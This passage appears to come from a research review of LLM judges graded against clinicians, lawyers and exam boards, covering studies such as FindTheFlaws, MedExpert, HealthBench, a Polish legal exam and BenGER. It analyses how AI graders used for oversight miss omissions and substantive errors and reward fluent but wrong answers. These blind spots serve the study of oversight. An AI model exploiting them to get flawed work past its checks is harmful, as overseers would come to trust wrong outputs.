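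One variant of the swapping experiment comes close to that case. For questions on which the judge disagreed with the original reference, the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. Accuracy was almost the same with both references. Lee and colleagues read this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference fits their beliefs. It also means that the original reference did no visible extra harm by contradicting the judge, perhaps because models hold their mistaken beliefs less firmly. The recovery in *No Free Labels* suggests the same. A reference therefore seems to work well when the judge simply lacks knowledge, but the danger is greater when the judge is confident and out of date, for example about decades-old medical advice that has recently changed.

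### Noticing a flaw and locating it

A judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, and neither an accept-or-reject verdict nor the agreement rate calculated from it shows this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains solutions in which experts marked or described the errors, so that a judge's explanation can be compared with the real problem.

In one part of the collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote arguments for both possible answers to 113 questions about surgery, law, and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence and explained any fault they found. The main Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. The scores below count only sentences on which the reviewers agreed. Other experts did the same task to provide a human baseline. Three clinicians voted on the surgery sentences, and a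 single expert judged each law or Lojban sentence. A Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the reviewers'.

| | Flawed sentences flagged | Flaw correctly explained | Correct sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: experts | 90% | 85% | 92% |
| Surgery: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 82% | 89% |
| Surgery: o3-mini | 85% | 82% | 94% |
| Law: expert | 82% | 59% | 96% |
| Law: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 82% | 92% |
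| Law: o3-mini | 49% | 46% | 92% |
| Lojban: expert | 87% | 87% | 99% |
| Lojban: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 62% | 70% |
| Lojban: o3-mini | 90% | 72% | 67% |

In surgery, the two models did about as well as the experts. In law, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained more of the flaws than the lawyer did. But there were only ten legal questions, and the Claude model that marked the explanations may favour another Claude model's phrasing. The experts were clearly ahead of every model only in Lojban.

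The Lojban rows also show why locating the flaw matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a larger share of the flawed sentences than the expert did, but it gave the right reason for only 62% of them and rejected 30% of the correct sentences. The expert's two figures for flawed sentences are identical, which suggests that the expert knew what was wrong with nearly every sentence they flagged. The model seems to have tended to flag Lojban sentences whether or not they were flawed, probably because its training data contained little Lojban.

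Recchia and colleagues found the same kind of suspicion on GPQA Diamond questions, for which experts had written or revised deliberately misleading solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96% of the flawed solutions and located the first error in 53%, but it accepted only 38% of the correct ones. This is the opposite of the leniency in *Do Before You Judge*. The prompt asked the judge to identify any errors, which may have encouraged it to find some. Whether a judge leans towards accepting or rejecting evidently depends on the task, the instructions and the system being judged.

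Weaker judges can fail both to notice that an answer is flawed and to identify what is wrong with it. On medical questions chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 24% of the flawed answers and identified the real problem in 5%.

Flaws were hardest to find when the conclusion was right. The researchers gave judges explanations of why a computer program did or didn't work. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, o3-mini and the human programmers each found the flaw about 60% of the time. When it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, o3-mini found the flaw 24% of the time and the programmers 26%. Some of that drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as the flaw, because often only one of the two original annotators had found one. The drop still suggests that a correct conclusion makes bad reasoning hard to see, even for people who know the subject.

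### Longer answers and newer judges

Most of these tests use questions with one known right answer, which makes it possible to tell whether the judge knew it, but references also help most on such questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that references helped judges on single-answer questions. On news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary beside the source article removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

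Mathematical proofs are a step towards longer work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that, on manual review, 16 of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error. A reference solution appears to help a judge avoid mistaking good writing for good mathematics.

The judges in the main experiments are also old. GPT-4o was the strongest in *No Free Labels*, and current models can answer many more of those questions. The size of the 2024 gap is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do in late 2026, though the systems being judged have improved too. Anyone can repeat the split between answerable and unanswerable questions with a new pair of models. In the more recent *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), hiding the marking scheme clearly reduced LLM graders'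 agreement with human graders about how proofs ranked. Even with the scheme, the leading reasoning models agreed with one another considerably more than with the humans. On a second set of proofs, where the standard was a consensus of LLMs using a rubric, graders given the rubric matched the standard slightly better than they matched each other. Without the rubric, they matched each other better than the standard, so a panel of models is no substitute for the missing reference.

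*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. On all but a few problems, all three classified a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a more modest result than it sounds, because an overseer that accepted every step would make the two shares equal. Still, exceeding that level means the models did some real checking, and it takes them outside the condition under which Dorner and colleagues proved the factor of two.

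## LLM judges compared with clinicians

Researchers usually test LLM judges in medicine by comparing their verdicts with those of clinicians. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians, with about 10 years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, with about 15. For each field, the researchers wrote 25 instructions on subjects such as food allergies or anxiety. They used three models that are now old. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each instruction, and the experts chose the better answer. GPT-4, acting as the judge, compared the answers in the same pairs and chose the one it rated better.

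GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of choices and with the psychologists on 60%. These figures rose to 68% and 64% when it was prompted to act as an expert in the field. The experts agreed with one another more often, at 75% in dietetics and 72% in mental health. GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with either group of experts.

These differences are uncertain. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 instructions counted once. If so, the expert role added only one agreement per field, and each figure has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the experts.

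The experts and GPT-4 also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate. The table shows how often they agreed.

| Aspect | Dietetics | Dietetics, expert role | Mental health | Mental health, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
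| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Each instruction had two questions, spread over five aspects, so each percentage is based on about ten instructions. Most of the changes in agreement under the expert role therefore reflect a different result on a single instruction. The exception is clarity in mental health, where agreement fell by 30 percentage points.

In explaining their judgments, the experts put accuracy and harm first. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another thought a person with diabetes needed to hear about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist objected to an answer that gave the reader a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 didn't flag problems like these, and its explanations often repeated details from the question or the answers.

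GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts liked useful detail but often preferred something short and simple. One psychologist praised a brief answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. Both GPT-4 and the experts favoured answers that sent people to a professional. GPT-4 explained its choices only after making them, so its explanations may not describe what led to those choices.

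### Agreement across kinds of task

Two reviews from 2026 collect many such comparisons. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, 43 of which used general-purpose judges. The other six included Szymanski and colleagues' study, where the judge was specialised only by a prompt that gave it an expert role. The review reports that agreement falls as tasks become less structured, but the ranges it gives for agreement mix several statistics.

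| Kind of task | Reported range | Statistics behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Structured documentation and extraction | 0.82–0.93 | An intraclass correlation of 0.82, agreement rates of 82% and 92%, and a 93% share of "usable" outputs |
| Summaries and reports | 0.64–0.79 | Rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.79, and a kappa of 0.74 |
| Complex reasoning, such as diagnosis | 0.47–0.71 | An intraclass correlation of 0.47, macro-F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement rates of 64% to 68% |

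An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, so 1 means perfect agreement. A rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the outputs, and it can be perfect even if one judge scores everything a point too high. An intraclass correlation of 0.82 is strong agreement, but two judges could agree on 82% of outputs mostly by chance. The decline in agreement from structured tasks to complex reasoning is plausible, but its steepness can't be determined from these ranges. The review also gives a wider range for diagnostic reasoning, 0.47 to 0.90, but the 0.90 appears to come from a study that compared AI systems with each other, without any human experts.

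The larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies and reports each measure of agreement with experts separately. Agreement rates ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10, and correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. At most 36 of the 134 studies supplied these figures, and researchers whose LLM judge did badly may be less likely to publish.

Narrow questions usually produced higher agreement here too. Judges agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 factual statements from accounts of hospital stays, but on 73% of ratings of counselling replies. But the lowest agreement rate, 66%, came from a highly structured task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a medical term matched a standard concept correctly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all. Choosing between these four verdicts required a precise understanding of medical terms. A structured format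 doesn't seem to make up for missing knowledge when the question depends on it.

### As close to physicians as physicians are to each other

Li and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with physicians on complex reasoning about as well as physicians agreed with each other. One of the two large benchmarks they cite is MedHELM, a set of medical tasks. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a jury of three models and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

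The other benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench. To validate its automated grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met criteria and compared their yes-or-no verdicts with a model's. According to Li and colleagues, agreement measured by macro-F1 was between 0.572 and 0.706 for a model and a physician, and between 0.569 and 0.730 for two physicians. Of the several models OpenAI tried, GPT-4.1 came closest to the physicians. The 2026 test of Gemma-4-31B on HealthBench verdicts gave similar results with a newer, open model.

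This is good evidence that a model can apply a physician's criteria, but the grader didn't have to come up with the criteria itself, and that is the step where an expertise gap would matter most.

A judge can also agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other, yet make different mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed mostly about borderline answers, and a judge may not follow the same pattern. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are clear and the rest are borderline. Physicians always agree on the clear ones, and on each borderline answer a physician gives the more common verdict 70% of the time. Two physicians then agree on all 50 clear answers and on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) of the borderline ones, for a total of 79.

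A judge that always gives the more common verdict on borderline answers agrees with a physician on 35 of them, so it can get 6 of the 50 clear answers wrong and still reach a total of 79. Those 6 could include dangerous advice that any physician would have caught.

### Same verdict, different reasons

An LLM judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict without identifying the same problem. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on omissions, which are especially hard for a patient to notice. If an answer describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

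The researchers used two sets of answers. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had noted each omission and how much harm it could do. An answer counted as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, and 34% did. The other set was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. Physicians had written the criteria for these, but GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of its criteria, and 77% did.

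The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training. Each scored the answers on a three-point scale for missing content, on a five-point scale for potential harm, and with a checklist of specific points. DeLucia and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the scores separated complete from incomplete answers. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing gives 0.50.

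On MedExpert, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, so the judges were close to guessing. On HealthBench, the two scales had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.66. The checklist scored 0.85 to 0.93 there, but it used the same physician-written criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to make the labels, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones in either set. OpenBioLLM did no better overall than Llama, so extra medical training did not solve the problem.

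Better prompts mostly changed how often the judges flagged an answer. With worked examples and an instruction to look for omissions, Llama flagged 68% of HealthBench's incomplete answers on the five-point scale, up from 27%. Its AUC barely changed (0.65 before and 0.64 after) because it also flagged more of the complete answers. On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini caught 93% of the incomplete answers on the same scale, but it flagged roughly 90% of all answers.

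GPT-5 Mini then compared the reasons that judges and clinicians gave. In the 8,725 cases where both called an answer incomplete, the judge raised the clinician's main concern 24.6% of the time. In another 45.2% the concerns overlapped but the specifics differed, and in 30.2% they had nothing in common. For example, a clinician faulted an answer about exercise in pregnancy for not warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge faulted the same answer for not saying when to stop exercising or mentioning conditions that can make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia.

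About 70% of the pairs had at least some overlap, so the figures don't fully support DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that most of the shared verdicts were coincidences. The judge's reasons can also differ from the clinician's without being worse, and its points about exercise in pregnancy seem medically serious too. GPT-5 Mini was itself one of the judges, which is another reason to treat the percentages as rough. The mismatch still matters if someone uses the judge's comments to improve an answer, because the revision could address those comments and still leave out the warning that the clinician wanted.

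When a judge passed an answer that the clinicians considered incomplete, it usually did not identify the omission (77% of such misses on the three-point scale). Worked examples cut that share to 50%, but the share in which the judge identified the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 points. The examples therefore helped the judge find omissions but barely improved its assessment of how serious they were.

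In 50% to 81% of the false alarms, depending on the rubric, the judge flagged something that the clinician regarded as optional. A judge's instructions can also produce false alarms. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge check clinical notes that an LLM had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They told the judge to flag any claim that nobody had stated in the conversation. It marked 35.2% of claims as invented, while human annotators marked 10.4%. Many of the extra flags were ordinary medical inferences, such as a likely stomach ulcer in someone with burning pain who takes antacids.

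The judge's rate fell to 9.1% when its instructions allowed reasonable inference and it could consult medical reference material. Because both changes happened together, the result can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Similar overall rates also don't prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

### Generous scores for mental-health replies

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on a much larger scale. It collected ten replies, one from a human and nine from different models, to each of 1,000 single messages from people seeking mental-health support. Three experts with psychiatric training rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each produced the same number.

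The LLM judges scored leniently on nearly every quality. The table shows the range across the four judges. Consistency is an intraclass correlation that ignores differences in leniency and measures only how well the judge and the experts agreed on the differences between the models that wrote the replies.

| Quality | Judge's average score minus experts' | Consistency with experts |
|---|---|---|
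| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

Inflated scores are easier to fix than disagreements about ranking, because a constant excess doesn't change the ranking and researchers can subtract it. Subtraction can't help with safety and relevance, where the judges and experts disagreed about which models were better. Claude agreed most closely with the experts on both qualities, and o4-mini and Gemini agreed least. These estimates are very uncertain because each rests on the average scores of only nine sources of replies. For example, GPT-4o's consistency on safety was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.86.

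The low figure for safety may be partly a statistical effect. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, and intraclass correlations drop when scores differ this little, much as kappa does when one verdict is rare. The judges' squared errors were smallest on safety, because both the experts and the judges gave nearly every reply close to full marks.

GPT-4o and o4-mini apparently rated a reply's relevance to someone in distress by different criteria than the experts did. A narrow range of expert scores doesn't explain the models' lower consistency on relevance, because the experts' averages for relevance and for understanding covered almost the same range, from about 4.1 to 4.9. GPT-4o's consistency was 0.53 on relevance and 0.82 on understanding, and o4-mini's was 0.34 and 0.87.

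The averages also give little evidence of whether a judge would catch a single dangerous reply. If a model gives one reply in 1,000 that deserves a 1 for safety and the judge gives it a 5, the model's average rises by only 0.004. A judge could therefore rank models very well but still be useless for deciding which replies a person should see. The o4-mini judge gave an average safety score of 4.97 out of 5, so it can have given few replies a low score.

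### Are the missed errors the dangerous ones?

Some of the errors that LLM judges miss could clearly harm patients. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts flagged harmful advice that GPT-4 missed. MedExpert counted an answer as incomplete only if an omission was worse than mild, so judges that did little better than guessing must have missed some omissions that could hurt a patient. These judges were cheaper or older models, and a leading model of late 2026 might do much better.

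There is very little evidence on whether LLM judges are worse at catching dangerous errors than harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies in their review had tested whether a judge's scores reflect the difference between a minor error and a life-threatening one. Thirteen of the studies used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. Life-threatening errors are rare, so a few experts looking at a small sample will see few or none.

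Tests on ordinary material may also overstate how well an LLM judge performs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78. When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24. Part of the drop could come from a change in how common each verdict was, but results on altered material are more relevant to oversight because an overseer's job is to notice when something is wrong.

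Li and colleagues also warn of shared ignorance, in which an LLM judge and the system it evaluates make the same factual errors because they were trained on similar data. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts can reveal such an error if the sample contains it and the experts know the correct answer. The risk is greatest for rare diseases and for patients poorly described in the training data, and a small expert panel may also lack a specialist in these cases.

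An LLM judge and a clinician who see only the text can agree completely on advice that is wrong for the person who asked. Advice that is right for most people can harm someone with kidney disease or a particular drug history. None of the 49 studies examined whether the judge had such information about the patient or used it properly.

A direct test would use answers with known errors of different severity and report the share the judge misses at each level. MedExpert could be used for this test because its clinicians labelled omissions as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, but DeLucia and colleagues' main results group everything above mild together. A judge that misses half of the moderate omissions and none of the life-threatening ones would be far safer than a judge with the opposite pattern, but the two could have the same AUC.

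## LLM judges compared with lawyers and chemists

A legal text can look professional and still misstate the law, so law is a good field for testing whether an LLM judge notices substantive errors in well-written text. Law also has many experts who are used to marking long answers, because law schools and professional bodies set them in exams.

### High marks for a failed exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam requires candidates to write a judgment in an unfamiliar case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The official examining committee marked the three judgments out of 100. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case. Each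 cell of the table gives the committee's mark first, then the LLM judge's.

| Part of the mark | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
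| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

Passing requires at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three models failed, but the judge gave all of them marks far above 50.

The committee and the LLM judge disagreed most about the models' use of the law. The models cited articles that don't exist, misapplied real ones, or repeated provisions already mentioned in the case description. The committee gave no points for this, while the judge gave 28 out of 30 every time. The judge's totals for the models were also within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were 29 points apart, so subtracting a fixed amount from every mark would not correct the judge's scoring.

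Karp and colleagues report that the committee was also misled at first, because the judgments looked formally correct and their flaws became clear only on closer reading. This suggests that lay readers of legal advice may miss such flaws.

This was one case with three answers, GPT-4o is an old model, and the paper contradicts itself about whether the case called for one adjudicator or three. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher, although its members said the texts were so far below human work that this made no difference. But harshness can hardly explain a gap of 0 to 28 on provisions, since some of the provisions don't exist.

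### Whether a judge can replace an expert

GPT-4o did much better on Swiss law exams. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collected 340 exams from the University of Zurich, with model answers by the professors who taught the courses. Three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law independently marked 50 AI-written answers from 0 to 10, and their marks differed by 1.95 points on average. The correlation between experts averaged 0.70, but weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was only 0.49. Kappa also falls when one expert is consistently stricter than another, which does not affect correlation, so the experts probably agreed more about which answers were better than about how many points they deserved.

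When experts differ this much, a judge can't match them all. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror introduced in 2025, checks whether the judge could replace one of them. It leaves out each expert in turn and compares that expert's marks and the judge's with the marks of the remaining experts. The judge counts as able to replace the omitted expert if it is closer to the others on enough answers that chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can also allow the judge a margin because it is cheaper than an expert. The judge passes if it could replace at least half of the experts.

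The judge in LEXam used the lowest of the marks given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. It beat the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, and passed without needing any margin. GPT-4o alone also outperformed the experts. The researchers apparently compared several judges and combinations on the same 50 answers, which would inflate the results of the one they chose, but these wins are large enough to allow for some inflation.

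The contrast with Poland may be due to the prompt. Two of the LEXam researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, revised it on a pilot sample until they were satisfied with the judge's marks. The final version penalises invented and incorrect citations, which the Polish judge missed. The countries, languages and text lengths also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

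The test favors judges whose scores fall in the middle of the experts' scores. Suppose three experts give an answer 4, 7 and 10, and the judge gives it 7. When the test leaves out the first expert, the other two average 8.5, which is 1.5 points from the judge's score and 4.5 from the first expert's. The distances are the same when it leaves out the third expert, and the judge ties with the second. The judge therefore matches or beats each expert, although nobody has established which expert was right. Fan and colleagues found that LLM judges were furthest from the experts on answers the experts disagreed about.

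### When the marking rules are silent

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges gave the same 15 answers marks out of 10. The examiners disagreed, although all the markers had the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three main LLM judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On two of the three questions, it was 0.75 within both groups. The difference came entirely from the remaining question, mainly from three answers to it.

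Those three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the case, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The rules don't specify which range applies when an answer omits the deciding provision.

| Answer | Strictest examiner | Other two examiners | Three main LLM judges |
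|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 and 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Second | 1 | 7 and 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 and 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

All three judges named the missing provision in their explanations for all three answers, but they gave the omission less weight than the strict examiner did.

Most of the other models did the same. For 16 of the 26 judges, the average mark on these answers was within the lenient examiners' range of 6 to 8, and for another six it was less than a point outside. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's marks, on two of the three answers. Almost all of the 26 models, which came from many companies, missed a view that a qualified examiner holds, though one strict examiner and three answers to one question are too few to estimate how common that view is among Thai examiners.

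Developers usually make this worse by choosing as judge the model that agrees best with the examiners' average. Two lenient examiners then outweigh one strict one, and a model that shares the strict view isn't chosen. Yet the strict view may be safer for an overseer, because someone who relies on the right conclusion for the wrong reason may apply it to the next case, where the exception doesn't hold.

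Eight of the judges had also taken the exam, and their results suggest that the reference answer made up for some missing knowledge. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 on the exam and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20. The grades they gave as judges correlated almost equally well with those of one lenient examiner (0.75 for Grok and 0.72 for Claude), but Grok's correlated less well with those of the other (0.48 against Claude's 0.74).

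Some of the smaller models marked more crudely. GPT-5.4 Mini noted that the reasoning in the disputed answers was wrong or incomplete, then gave them 7.5 or 8 because the conclusions were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Both models wrote explanations that fitted the task, so someone reading only those would not have noticed the problem.

### The same judge on human and AI writing

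An LLM judge that does well on students' answers may do worse on an AI system's answers, the kind an overseer has to assess. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam cases in German law. Candidates write a full solution in a fixed form, stating the rule, defining its elements, applying each one to the facts and drawing a conclusion. A solution can follow this form fluently and still fail to connect the rule to the facts.

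The researchers took 15 cases and chose three solutions to each, one by a person working without AI, one by a person using it and one by an AI system alone. Five reviewers shared the blind marking, and each of the 45 solutions got three independent reviews. The person who wrote each case also marked its three solutions. The main LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was given the case, a reference solution and the solution to be marked, but not the name of whoever had written it. The people and the LLM judge used the same 100-point rubric, which covers ten aspects and has a pass mark of 50.

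The three reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. That gap is often large enough to separate a fail from a good pass. Nagl and colleagues call it comparable to the result of an experiment by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams. On the German scale from 0 to 18, the average range was 6.47 grade points in Hufeld's experiment and 5.2 in BenGER. But a range grows with the number of graders. If marks are roughly normally distributed, a range of 5.2 among three people means nearly twice as much disagreement as a range of 6.47 among 23.

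The judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers', 0.01 points lower on human-written solutions (including the 15 that people wrote with AI help) and 0.5 points lower on AI-written ones. Its errors on individual solutions were much larger, averaging 10.8 points on the human-written ones and 13.1 on the AI-written ones. Agreement on pass or fail, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for human-written solutions and 0.40 for AI-written ones.

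In the replacement test, with a margin in the judge's favour, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, where it could replace three of the five reviewers, but failed on AI-written ones, where it could replace none. The result was the same when the researchers used the case author's marks as the standard.

That exaggerates the difference. There were only 15 AI-written solutions, and each reviewer marked between 7 and 11 of them. With so few, a judge has to be at least as close as the reviewer on a larger share of solutions to pass. GPT-5.4-mini passed against one reviewer by being at least as close on 13 of 21 human-written solutions (62%), but did not pass against another when it was at least as close on 6 of 9 AI-written ones (67%). The table adds up these comparisons for four of the six judges in the study.

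| Judge | Solutions | Judge's average minus reviewers' | At least as close as the reviewer | Reviewers it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Human-written | 0.0 | 55 of 90 (61%) | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AI-written | −0.5 | 18 of 45 (40%) | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Human-written | −2.1 | 45 of 84 (54%) | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AI-written | +1.4 | 29 of 45 (64%) | 1 of 5 |
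| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Human-written | +0.6 | 52 of 90 (58%) | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AI-written | +6.9 | 21 of 45 (47%) | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Human-written | +2.1 | 50 of 90 (56%) | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI-written | +5.8 | 21 of 45 (47%) | 0 of 5 |

Three of these judges also did worse on AI-written solutions by the simple count. Opus 4.7 did better on them, and could replace fewer reviewers only because the sample was smaller. The failure on AI-written solutions is therefore probably real for GPT-5.4-mini but not common to all judges. The pass on human-written solutions is also uncertain. The researchers call that result a promising direction, because five reviewers are too few to establish it.

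Disagreement among the reviewers doesn't explain why GPT-5.4-mini did worse. They agreed about as well on AI-written solutions (an intraclass correlation of 0.69) as on solutions by people working without AI (0.71). They agreed least on solutions people wrote with AI help (0.46). Those solutions are in the human-written group, and a judge can match a reviewer more easily when the reviewers disagree widely.

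The correlation between the LLM judge's and the reviewers' scores for legal correctness fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on AI-written ones. It fell at least as much for issue spotting and knowledge of legal doctrine. Nagl and colleagues report that some of the remaining disagreement concerns solutions that reach their outcome by a different route from the reference. A judge that relies on the reference can see that such a solution departs from it, but must know the law to tell whether the route is valid.

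A judge therefore needs to be tested on the kind of output it will assess. A law school could find GPT-5.4-mini as good as a typical reviewer on its students' scripts, then use it to check an AI system's legal advice, where it may be worse. Any correction for leniency also needs to be measured on that kind of output. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.8 points more generous than the reviewers on human-written solutions and 18.2 points more generous on AI-written ones, so subtracting the first figure from its marks for AI-written solutions would leave them about 11 points too high. Across all 15 cases, the AI systems' solutions had a pass rate of 74% under Gemini's marks, which fell to 46% once the researchers subtracted its leniency on AI writing.

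The choice of judge mattered less for ranking the AI systems. The five other judges put all 12 in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97.

### One criterion at a time

LLM judges can sometimes grade AI-written answers well. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and several LLM judges graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 professional tasks in law and finance. They marked whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric that other experts had written for the task.

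| Judge | Kappa with the experts | Macro-F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the three models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The figures combine law and finance, so agreement in law alone could be higher or lower.

As in HealthBench, experts had already put their knowledge into the criteria, so the judges had an easier job than in BenGER. Each criterion had to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to decide it. One example criterion deducts points if the answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code where that section is irrelevant. Because an expert has already determined that it is irrelevant, the judge only has to check whether the answer mentions it.

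A judge and an expert can also agree on most criteria and still give the whole answer different scores. PRBench's legal rubrics have a median of 17 criteria. If the judge and the expert each time have a 90% chance of agreeing, independently, they will agree on all 17 criteria only 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). Their totals may still be close if the judge is sometimes stricter than the expert and sometimes more lenient. But if the judge is more lenient whenever they disagree, and the criteria carry equal weight, its total will be 10 points out of 100 too high on average.

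Criteria also differ in importance. Akyürek and colleagues weight them from −10 to 10, with the highest weights for points an answer fails without. Kappa counts every criterion equally, so a judge that errs only on the most heavily weighted criteria could have the same kappa as one that errs only on optional details.

Finally, a rubric can only include what its author foresaw. An independent expert agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, which is good evidence that they are valid, but not that they cover every serious mistake. Nobody writing a rubric in advance could have listed the articles that the models in the Polish exam would invent. A judge working through a rubric may have no criterion for such an error, while a person marking the whole answer can deduct points for it.

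### Fluent and false in chemistry

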